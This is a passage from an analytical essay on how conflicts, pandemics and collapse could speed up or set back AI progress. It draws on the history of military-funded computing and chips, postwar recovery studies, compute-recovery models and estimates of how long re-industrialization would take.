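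Computing gained more from the Cold War, when American laboratories had military funding and were not under attack. Ruttan attributes IBM's decision to sell commercial computers to the Korean War. IBM then built the computers for SAGE, an air-defense system that used radar data to track aircraft and choose which fighters to send. When the first part of SAGE began operating in 1958, missiles, which it could not stop, were already starting to replace bombers as the main threat. But SAGE had required reliable memory, immediate responses and computers that exchanged data over telephone lines, all of which had civilian uses. IBM drew on this experience when it built a reservation system for American Airlines.

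### From radar to the transistor

Wartime radar needed crystals that could detect very high-frequency signals, so MIT's Radiation Laboratory supported germanium research at Purdue University. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, writes that Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, built on such work when it invented the transistor in 1947. But Bell Labs had begun its own research in the 1930s to improve the telephone network, and the military did not pay directly for the invention.

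After a private demonstration of the transistor in 1948, the Bell Labs physicist William Shockley asked an army scientist whether the Purdue group had already discovered the same effect in secret. It had not, but it was probably only six months away. The transistor would therefore have arrived only slightly later without Bell Labs, though the delay might have been longer without the wartime research on materials, which helped both groups.

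Military money mattered most once companies had to make transistors in large numbers. By 1953 the army was paying for about half of Bell Labs' transistor development, according to Ruttan. Mowery reports that the Defense Department was also funding trial production lines at five companies, and that the military distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell Labs conference on the technology. Antitrust policy, which had nothing to do with war, also helped the industry. AT&T settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license its patents cheaply to everyone.

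### What guaranteed purchases did for chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented it in 1958 with little military funding. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that the first chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced. They were worth the price only where size and power consumption mattered most, as in missiles and spacecraft.

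FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the view that two government decisions brought chips into large-scale production. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the air force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Apollo used about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, and by 1965 the air force was buying even more for Minuteman. The sales figures below come from the website History of Computer Communications, and the prices come from the economist John Tilton.

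| Year | Total chip sales | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The early prices are rough. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the 1963 average at $20.

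Mowery cites Tilton's finding that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time the number of devices ever made doubled. The table fits this well. Dividing sales by price implies that the number of chips ever made rose from about 80,000 in 1962 to about 244 million in 1968, or 11.6 doublings. The price fell by 95%, which is 23% per doubling.

The same figures roughly show how much time the government's orders saved. Without those orders, and with private purchases unchanged, companies would have made about 3 million chips by the end of 1965 instead of 12 million. With them, the industry reached 3 million about a year earlier, so the orders saved at least a year. They probably saved several years, because most private buyers came only after military orders had brought the price down.

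Like a prize, the promise of a large military order encouraged companies to develop products with their own money, as Texas Instruments did. Orders also went to companies that received little research funding. In 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal research contracts in the industry but made 63% of its sales.

### Did wartime research have lasting effects?

The best evidence on a whole crisis research program comes from *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), a study of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the American research effort in the Second World War. From 1940 to 1945 the office signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

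Gross and Sampat collected the contracts from archives and matched 3,137 inventions to patent records. They grouped patents into "clusters", each covering one field of technology in one county. They then compared clusters by the share of their patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office had funded. Clusters with large and small shares had grown at similar rates before 1940. A cluster with twice the wartime share of another produced about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to prewar levels.

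Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime research created local concentrations of skilled people and companies, which then attracted others. The growth did not come mainly from wartime contractors or from patents that cited wartime inventions, and it was similar in clusters that received little government money after the war. By 1980, electrical industries employed roughly 90% more people in counties that had done related wartime research than in counties that had not, although no prewar employment data were available for comparison.

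Some of this growth may have moved from elsewhere, since patenting fell in clusters with little wartime research. But Gross and Sampat also compared countries, and found that in the most heavily funded fields, American patenting rose over 50% more after the war than patenting in Britain and France. That suggests a national gain, though war damage in Europe could explain part of the difference.

The long-run benefits also took years to appear. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, patenting doubled during the war, fell back to about its prewar level and began to grow rapidly only in the early 1950s. If transformative AI is three to ten years away, much of the benefit from a similar program would come too late to affect its arrival.

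### What would have happened anyway?

Ruttan argues that military research and purchases were behind six technologies with very wide uses, including aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors and the internet. Armed forces will buy expensive early versions of a technology that private firms might not develop, since firms seldom wait twenty years for a return. In Ruttan's imagined history without military involvement, the first commercial electronic computer appears in 1960 instead of the early 1950s, a practical method for making integrated circuits in 1968 instead of 1958, and the internet browser in 2002 instead of 1990.

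Ruttan calls these dates subjective, and some of them look too late. His imagined history puts the first commercial use of the transistor in 1965, but hearing-aid makers were selling models with transistors by 1953 because transistors were smaller and used less power. A review article in *The Economics of Peace and Security Journal* judged the book's research too casual to support its conclusions. Delays of eight to twelve years are better treated as an upper estimate.

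The answer also depends on how far back one looks. In the 1960s a Pentagon study called HINDSIGHT traced twenty weapons systems back about twenty years and found that military needs had motivated most of the important research. Studies for the National Science Foundation looked further back and found a larger role for science with no military purpose. Both could be right if peacetime science provided the ideas and military money turned them into products sooner.

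The economic historian Alexander Field, who called the 1930s unusually productive, thinks the Second World War did American industry more harm than good. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth in all. In 1948 it was still about 9% below its 1941 level. Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* explains that factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products. What they learned was mostly useful only for those products, which the United States soon stopped making. *Economics of the Second World War* also reports Field's claim that the war interrupted the 1930s' progress in innovation and skills.

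Field's results are compatible with Gross and Sampat's because mass production and research are different activities. A factory that had learned to build bombers faster had little use for that skill in 1946, but a company that had learned to make chips for missiles could sell similar chips to computer makers. Military demand therefore helps a civilian technology most when military and civilian buyers need nearly the same product.

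Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, is a more recent example of guaranteed purchases. The government ordered hundreds of millions of doses and paid companies to start manufacturing before trials showed that the vaccines worked. Pfizer took no government research money but received a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable if regulators authorized the vaccine. They did so in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

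Researchers had already worked on similar vaccines for decades, so Warp Speed mainly removed waiting and financial risk. AI companies have less waiting to remove, because they already build data centers before they know whether the models will pay for them. Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* recommends parts of the wartime approach for other crises but warns against applying it everywhere.

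### Military demand for AI today

The war in Ukraine has created urgent demand for AI, mostly for narrow tasks. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides use software that can steer a drone through the last part of its flight. This software must run on small, cheap chips. By late 2024, one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video, according to its founder. The video is valuable for recognizing tanks from the air but helps little in building an AI that can do most jobs.

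The Maven system, which American forces used in the 2026 war on Iran, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. It now combines many kinds of intelligence to help officers choose targets. The language models that armed forces have added to such systems come from companies that developed them mainly for civilian customers. Mowery had already observed this reversal in electronics, where technology now often moves from civilian products to military ones and the Defense Department has much less influence over how it develops.

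Government spending on computing is much smaller relative to private spending than it was in the Minuteman era. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four contracts total at most $800 million, about 0.2% of the $410 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested that year.

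An emergency program could be much larger. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The original project cost about 0.4% of American economic output in its most expensive year. That share of today's output would be roughly $125 billion, or about 17% of the $740 billion that the same four companies plan to invest in 2026, and the program would spend much of it competing with them for scarce memory and packaging.

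Combining the companies' computers might speed up AI more than extra money would. If three equal developers merged, the new project would have three times the compute of each. A developer whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would need 1.2 years to get that far alone. If compute accounts for half of AI progress, the merger would save about seven months. But reorganizing could waste months, and secrecy could keep useful ideas from everyone else, as it did with Colossus.

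### When a conflict would speed AI up

The historical cases suggest that a conflict speeds up a general-purpose technology when three conditions hold. Researchers and their equipment have to be out of the enemy's reach, as they were in Massachusetts but not in Berlin. Supplies have to keep arriving, which for AI means chips above all. And the government has to want systems with wide uses, such as SAGE's computers, instead of products useful only in war. Most of the Cold War's contribution to computing came while all three conditions held, because the United States was preparing for a nuclear war that did not happen.

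A small change to the earlier formula for a chip shortage shows how much an emergency effort would have to achieve. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the normal pace of AI progress survives a crisis of *T* years, and that government support multiplies the surviving pace by *g*. Then

setback = *T* × (1 − *ag*).

The effort cancels the damage only if *g* is at least 1/*a*. For example, if progress would otherwise run at half speed, the government has to double that speed to break even.

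Such increases are possible in a neglected field. In 1946 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that five years of radar work had advanced the field by 25 years, which would make *g* equal to 5. The institute was judging its own work, and radar had received little money before the war. AI already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars and many of the best researchers, so an increase of 10% to 30% seems more realistic.

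With *g* at 1.25, a war over Taiwan that stopped new chips for two years and halved the pace of progress would set AI back nine months instead of a year. American laboratories would probably be safe from bombs, but the setback could be longer if the armed forces claimed scarce chips and engineers for drones, missiles and cyberattacks. Leaders would give general AI priority only if they believed it could decide the war.

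A long confrontation over Taiwan without a war could instead speed up AI progress. Taiwan would still export chips, and fear of China could bring public money, faster permits for power plants and more fabs outside the island. If this raised the pace of progress by 20% for five years, transformative AI would come a year sooner, unless the risk of war frightened investors enough to cancel the gain. The forum reader who thought a conflict over Taiwan might hasten transformative AI could therefore be right about a standoff, but probably not about a war that destroys the fabs.

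A nuclear war between major powers would meet none of the three conditions. Laboratories and power plants would be within reach of missiles, chip production would stop, and governments would need food and fuel more than AI. If progress fell to 5% of its normal pace, an emergency effort would have to speed it up twentyfold to return to normal.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might leave AI laboratories and chip factories undamaged. It could also alarm other governments into starting large defense programs, as the first Soviet atomic test did in 1949. But those programs would speed up AI only if food and chips kept moving between countries and governments spent the money on general AI rather than mainly on missile defenses and shelters.

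## How quickly could AI development resume if industry survives?

A war or pandemic can kill millions of people and still leave enough factories, power plants and working government for recovery to start soon. Economists have studied such recoveries most closely in places that were heavily bombed, many of which took ten to twenty years to recover. AI compute could recover much sooner if the chip fabs survived, because it was growing so fast before the catastrophe.

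### How bombed cities recovered

In the Second World War, American bombers destroyed about 2.2 million buildings in 66 Japanese cities, almost half the buildings there, and killed around 300,000 people. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein used population records for 303 cities to find out whether the damage lasted. By 1960 the typical bombed city had regained its former share of the population. When they allowed for how fast each city had grown before the war, full recovery took until 1965. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its prewar growth path.

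In Germany, recovery depended heavily on policy. *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities During World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2002) reports that 19 West German cities had lost more than a quarter of their people by 1946, and that 16 of them regained their prewar population before 1961. Four of five East German cities with similar losses never did. West Germany built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961, roughly twice as many per person as East Germany, whose government preferred to build new industrial towns. Millions of people also moved from East to West, so housing explains only part of the gap.

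*The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó 2012) found that West German factories stood partly idle because they could not get enough workers until cities rebuilt their housing. An undamaged fab could also lack workers if the homes around it were destroyed.

Vietnam was a harder test because it was much poorer. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 districts, a tenth of which had received about 70% of the bombs and shells. A simple comparison could mislead if the United States had chosen targets with unusually good or bad economic prospects. Bombing was heaviest near the 17th parallel, the border that foreign powers negotiated in 1954, so the study used each district's distance from it to estimate the effect of bombing. Heavily bombed districts still had somewhat lower consumption in the early 1990s, but by 2002, helped by extra state investment, they were no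 poorer than the others. *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* (Miguel and Roland, 2023) fixed an error, but the results barely changed.

These studies compare places within one country, so they cannot detect damage shared by the whole country. If the war had made every Vietnamese district equally poor, Miguel and Roland would have found no effect. They note that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, although the two countries differ in many other ways. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes the research on bombing as mixed, and *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) argues that American bombs did lasting harm to the Laotian economy.

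There is less evidence on whole countries. Miguel and Roland cite a finding by Organski and Kugler that the economic effects of both world wars mostly disappeared after 15 to 20 years. West Germany and Japan recovered sooner. West German industrial output was back at its 1936 level by about 1950, and Japan's total output passed its wartime peak in the mid-1950s.

### What a global disaster would take away

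West Germany and Japan both had help from countries whose economies still worked. American aid paid for food and fuel when neither country could earn enough dollars to import them, and the Korean War later brought Japanese factories large orders. If a disaster struck every rich country, there might be no one able to send aid or buy exports.

Bombed cities could also draw on the rest of their own country. About 80% of the cities that Davis and Weinstein studied had almost no war damage. In the cities with casualties, only about 1% of residents died on average, and most of the missing population had left and could come back. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave buildings intact, but the missing residents could not return.

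Technical knowledge mostly survived as well. Japanese engineers who had designed warplanes went on to design cars and high-speed trains. AI development could recover in the same way if a disaster destroyed data centers, but less easily if it killed chip-fab engineers, whose skills are hard to write down. The postwar cases are a reasonable guide to recovery from a regional war, but a poor one if a disaster damages every industrial country at once.

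### A simple model of the setback

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the world's AI compute survives a disaster and that the total then grows *g*-fold a year. The time it takes to regain the old level is

*T* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The recent 2.5-fold annual growth in newly sold computing power is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar figure for all the AI chips in the world, whose total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a disaster destroyed 90% of the chips and the total then grew 2.5-fold a year, regaining the old level would take about 2.5 years.

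However, that calculation assumes that chip production has also fallen by 90%. If the fabs survive, recovery is much faster. When total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the past year make up 60% of it, and the next year's sales would equal 150% of the total before the catastrophe. Factories could therefore replace the lost 90% in about eight months. After three years, the world would have 14.7 times its old compute instead of 15.6 times, about three weeks behind the old trend.

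The table shows how other outcomes for chip production would change the recovery from a 90% loss of chips:

| Chip production after the disaster | Years to regain the old compute | Years behind the old trend, three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year, as before | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Halves, then grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Halves, then grows 1.5-fold a year | 1.7 | 2.1 |
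| Stops for a year, then grows as before | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Falls by 90%, then grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Losing the ability to make chips would slow AI development much more than losing existing chips. A war that halved chip production would do more lasting damage to AI, even if every data center survived, than missiles that destroyed most American data centers but spared the East Asian fabs.

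Slower growth also does more harm than it first appears to. With 1.5-fold growth, the world regains its old compute in a year, but after three years it has less compute than if production had halved and then grown at the old rate.

The old growth rate also depended on rapidly rising investment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have increased capital spending by about 70% a year, while chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only about 1.3-fold a year, and recovering from a 90% loss of both chips and production would take almost nine years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic if the fabs survive, because companies could restart machines they already own. It is more realistic if they have to build new fabs, each of which takes several years.

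Better algorithms would shorten the setback. If compute and algorithms each account for half of AI progress, as in the earlier examples, a 2.5-year loss of compute would set AI back by about 1.3 years. If the shortage also halved the rate of algorithmic progress until compute recovered, the setback would be about 1.9 years.

### How long the surviving chips would last

In a long shortage, some of the surviving chips would fail. Data center owners publish little about failure rates, but Meta reported that faults in chips or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model roughly 200 times in 54 days. The training used 16,384 Nvidia chips, so this rate is equivalent to a fault in about 8% of the chips a year. Some probably needed only a restart or a repair, so the share that failed permanently was smaller.

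In a shortage lasting a few years, the lack of new chips would set back compute growth more than the failure of old ones. Even if 8% of chips failed permanently each year, two-thirds would still work after five years without replacements. By the formula above, these failures would add about half a year to the five years of compute growth already lost to the shortage. If 20% failed each year, they would add 1.2 years.

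The short lifetimes often quoted for AI chips partly reflect competition from newer ones. Epoch AI finds that about four years after Nvidia releases a generation of chips, that generation and earlier ones usually provide less than half of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. This happens even when the old chips still work, because later chips are more powerful and more numerous. In a shortage, owners could also strip broken servers for parts.

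### What the survivors would still have

Losing 90% of AI chips in late 2026 would return the world's compute to roughly its mid-2024 level, but AI itself would not go back that far, because researchers would still have the methods published since then and, if copies survived, the models trained since then. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so copies exist in many countries. Companies guard their best models more closely and may keep them in fewer places.

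The surviving chips would also be more than enough to run these models. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If that total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, a surviving tenth would be equivalent to about 5 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and customers, so if a government gave one developer every surviving chip, that developer would have about three times as much compute. In practice, the chips would be scattered across many sites, making them hard to combine for one training run, and hospitals, banks and armies would want some of them.

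More efficient use of chips also helps. According to Epoch AI, the amount of work that AI agents can do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. Losing 90% of that capacity would return it to where it was only about a year and a half earlier.

Those AI systems could speed up rebuilding, for example by adapting a chip design to another company's fab or teaching new technicians from surviving manuals. They would help less with pouring concrete or restoring a broken power grid. Recovery could therefore be much faster than the postwar recoveries if it mainly needed software and engineering, but perhaps not if it mainly needed construction.

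### Why six lost weeks can cost three days

Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, but continued its other research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, about 6% of the training delay, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Much of the progress continues because researchers can use the pause to improve their methods and run smaller experiments.

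Recurring delays slow development more. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if these waits continued as AI took over more of the research, they would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same forecasting model as Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait for every new AI model would postpone superintelligence by about four months.

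The same distinction applies to disasters. A power cut that postpones one training run might delay AI by a few days, while years of electricity rationing would slow every run. If a disaster stopped the chips, the researchers and the power supply all for the same six weeks, the delay would be close to six weeks, because no other work could continue. The estimate for Anthropic is therefore evidence against assuming that lost time delays AI by the same amount, but it doesn't give a percentage that applies to wars.

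### Who would resume first?

If a disaster spared the United States, American companies would probably resume AI development first, since they have most of the world's AI compute. China has about a tenth of it, at smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is also more exposed than the United States to chip supply chain disruptions.

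If the disaster disabled the United States but spared China, the best available AI would fall back by about seven months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. AI would then improve more slowly because Chinese developers have fewer chips.

A war that disabled both countries would leave about 18% of AI compute elsewhere. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that loss equals less than two years of growth. American companies own many of the remaining data centers, but host governments could take them over. Making more chips would be harder, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to keep supplying one another while replacing the American software and machines they now use. If all four were spared, they would have a better chance of resuming together than any richer country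 would have alone.

### Would survivors still invest in AI?

The world could probably still afford to develop AI after a disaster. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If a disaster cut output by a third, the same spending would take about 1.5% of what was left. But companies spend that money because they expect customers to pay for AI, and governments would probably prioritize food, power and housing over data centers.

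Whether investors return could depend partly on whether they expect others to. The atomic bomb destroyed nearly every building within 2 km of the center of Hiroshima, yet *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) found that the center was again the city's main economic hub within five years. In the paper's model, people moved back because they expected others to do the same, which would bring customers and jobs. Natural advantages such as access to water did not explain the recovery. The model also allows an outcome in which the center stays empty because people expect it to.

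Chipmakers expand if they expect cloud companies to buy chips, and cloud companies buy chips if they expect AI developers to rent computing power. If all of them became pessimistic, the AI industry could stay small even with its factories intact. A large government order could give chipmakers a reason to expand, as military orders did for early chip companies.

Survivors would have reasons to place such orders. A pandemic that killed many workers would raise the value of machines that could replace them, and governments that expected another war would want AI for defense. But if people blamed AI for the disaster, they might choose not to rebuild the industry, which Chalmers would call a motivational defeater. A government that already wanted to slow AI could do so after a disaster by giving chip factories and data centers the lowest priority for electricity.

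## Could civilization rebuild computing after a collapse?

Japan and West Germany rebuilt with engineers, machines and foreign help that survivors of a worldwide collapse might not have. Survivors would have to restore industry before they could make chips. Several researchers have studied how industry might return, usually to find out whether humanity could recover at all, but few have studied chipmaking. Estimates of how long chipmaking would take to return therefore rest mostly on the history of the technology.

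### How many people would be left

Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considered three disasters of increasing severity and estimated how many people could live on without industrial food, water and power:

| Immediate deaths | Other damage | Alive after the disaster | Alive in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Tens of millions |
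| 90% | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions |
| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure, temporary cooling | 800,000 | Tens of thousands |

The last column assumes that these systems fail almost everywhere for more than six months. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought this was extremely unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and machines survived.

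Leftover food and goods would give some survivors a "grace period" of one to ten years to learn to farm. Many survivors would already know how, since between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming. City dwellers would be in more danger because they often lack the skills to feed themselves. All of the more than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the nineteenth-century Arctic, where the Inuit knew how to hunt and lived well.

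Killing everyone would still be very difficult. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. Rodriguez warns that this calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent. A long winter that starved many groups at once would make extinction more likely.

Recovering computing requires far more survivors than avoiding extinction does. A world of 50,000 people could survive and still have no prospect of making a transistor for many generations. Small populations also tend to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and only a large group is likely to include someone better.

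### Would industry return?

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that industry would probably return after a collapse. As the video channel A Happier World summarizes his argument, if 99% of people died, the 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy, libraries to read and probably some engineers and chemists. Recovery could still take centuries. According to *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, MacAskill put the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% without easily accessible fossil fuels.

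Rodriguez estimated how long re-industrialization would take in a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020. Humanity has industrialized only once, so nobody knows how long it normally takes. Rodriguez guessed that it would happen about 10,000 years after the start of farming on average, then estimated how much faster or slower survivors would be:

| Difference from the first time | Speed multiplied by |
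|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, more leftover goods | 0.5–1.5 |
| Books and machines to learn from | 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 |

The low ends multiply to about 2.7 and the high ends to 90. Dividing the 10,000 years by these numbers gives a range of about 100 to 3,700 years. On the more pessimistic assumption that humanity was lucky to industrialize so early and the average wait is 90,000 years, the range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

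Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, the factor Rodriguez was least sure about. Without it, the best guess is 1,100 to 18,000 years. The range that includes institutions is also too narrow, because it applies the speed-ups only to the average wait. Rodriguez's 90% interval for the wait before any speed-up was 500 to 30,000 years, and applying the speed-ups to that whole interval gives a range of 6 to 11,000 years.

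The starting assumption of a long random wait is also questionable, because it suits people who have never seen a steam engine. Survivors who know that engines, generators and vaccines work, and who can take apart broken machines, would not need the rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and new ideas that some historians credit for Britain's industrial revolution. This favors the low end of the range, provided the knowledge lasts. Rodriguez had become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for millennia, and so published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

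Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, is more doubtful. In an essay republished by Brewminate, Kemp argues that groups and institutions now hold much of the knowledge that individuals once held, and that few people could explain even how a zipper works. He therefore considers it unclear whether anyone could rebuild industrial society. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a permanent collapse is unlikely but does not rule it out.

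Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, he pointed out that library books explain how people do things now but not how to get there from nothing. A description of a modern steelworks is little help to someone with no furnace, no electricity and nobody to ask.

The optimists' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rodriguez worked under Dartnell's supervision and with MacAskill's guidance, and both Rodriguez and Dartnell contributed to MacAskill's book.

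### Is there enough energy?

Coal powered the first industrial revolution, and people have already mined much of the most accessible coal. But far more remains than Britain needed to industrialize. Rodriguez notes that the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, a surface mine that doesn't require deep shafts, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850.

In 1850 Britain burned roughly 2.5 tonnes of coal per person. At that rate, 80 million survivors would need 200 million tonnes a year. The US Geological Survey estimated that in 2013 the basin around the Wyoming mine held about 23 billion tonnes that companies could extract profitably. Subtracting what they have mined since and allowing for the coal's low heat content leaves enough for about 70 years. Dartnell also mentions coal close to the surface in China and Russia. Oil would be much harder to get, because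 most remaining deposits need advanced drilling.

To use coal, survivors would have to live near it or move it long distances, and abandoned pits would fill with water. If the collapse comes late, little coal may be left, since the world mines about 9 billion tonnes a year, roughly as much as Britain mined in total between 1700 and 1900.

Charcoal could replace coal for making iron. Brazil still uses it to make some of its steel. Making a tonne of iron takes about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, which is made from about 2.5 tonnes of dry wood, roughly what a hectare of temperate forest grows in a year. If 80 million people each used 100 kg of iron a year, they would need 80,000 square kilometers of forest, about the area of Austria. Making today's 1.9 billion tonnes of steel this way would take nearly half the world's forests. Charcoal could supply a small population but would become scarce as the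 population grew, as firewood did in Elizabethan England.

Electricity might be easier to restore than heat. The world's dams generate about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. If survivors kept 5% of that output, 80 million people could each have 2,750 kilowatt-hours a year, about three-quarters of today's world average. Turbines and generators can run for decades, though they need skilled repairs. People without a dam could build wind or water mills and attach generators. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator.

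Salvaged solar panels would help for a generation or two. A typical panel loses about half a percent of its output a year, so one that stays dry and unbroken would still produce 78% of its original output after fifty years. If 1% of the panels installed by the end of 2024 survived, they would supply 80 million people with about 360 kilowatt-hours each a year, enough for lights, radios and pumps but not furnaces. Inverters, which convert a panel's current for household use, would fail much sooner. Survivors could not easily replace the panels, because solar cells need silicon almost as pure as that in microchips. Dartnell doubts that a society could skip fossil fuels and go straight to solar panels, and suggests using mirrors to boil water for steam turbines.

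These figures make a permanent energy barrier unlikely for a society of tens of millions, though industry might grow slowly and only in certain places. Dartnell is more cautious. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer to whether people could industrialize without any fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

### Would each attempt be harder?

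*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that every civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, so the next one develops more slowly and has longer to suffer another disaster. Suppose that rebuilding takes *N* years with today's resources, that depletion multiplies this by *f*, and that the annual hazard of another collapse is *r*. The chance of finishing without one is

(1 − *r*)^(*Nf*).

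With *N* at 200 years and *r* at 0.3%, the chance is 55% if depletion has no effect and 9% if it makes rebuilding four times slower. But the essay's value of *f* is a guess, and its value of *r* comes from estimates for a world with nuclear weapons. A rebuilding society might have no working nuclear weapons for most of the 200 years.

Metals show how uncertain *f* is. The essay assumes that recycling loses 5% of a metal each time. If survivors recycled everything once a decade, half would be gone within about 130 years. Dartnell replies that rusted metal is still a rich ore. The starting stock also matters. The world has about 32 billion tonnes of steel in use, or 400 tonnes for each of 80 million survivors. If they could reach only 1% of it and each used 100 kg a year, it would last forty years without recycling.

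### What past collapses can show

Written records of past collapses exaggerate some losses and contain little about others. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, points out that most records come from emperors, nobles and scholars, who had the most to lose. Farmers may have lived much as before, or better without taxes. But their survival does not show that a society could keep skills that depended on cities.

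Jehn (2024) describes on a research blog an archaeological study by Riris and colleagues, which used radiocarbon dates to trace populations over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Societies with frequent declines tended to recover faster. Jehn suggests that modern civilization might recover slowly because it has little experience of decline. That is possible, but the societies with frequent declines may also have had simple economies that were easy to restart.

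Useful skills can disappear even when people can see what their ancestors made. The Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries after the Bronze Age collapse around 1200 BC. Rodriguez cites islanders in Vanuatu who lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, and Europeans who forgot how to make concrete while the Pantheon still stood. None of these societies had printed instructions in thousands of places. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries today, including about 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper could last for centuries.

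No society has ever lost electricity, machine tools and industrial chemistry and then recovered them without outside help. After the fall of Rome, Europeans could still learn from Byzantium and the Islamic world. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without doing much harm to technology, but most of the survivors already knew how to farm. These cases are therefore good evidence that population, farming and trade would recover, but poor evidence about whether chip manufacturing would.

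### From sand to a chip

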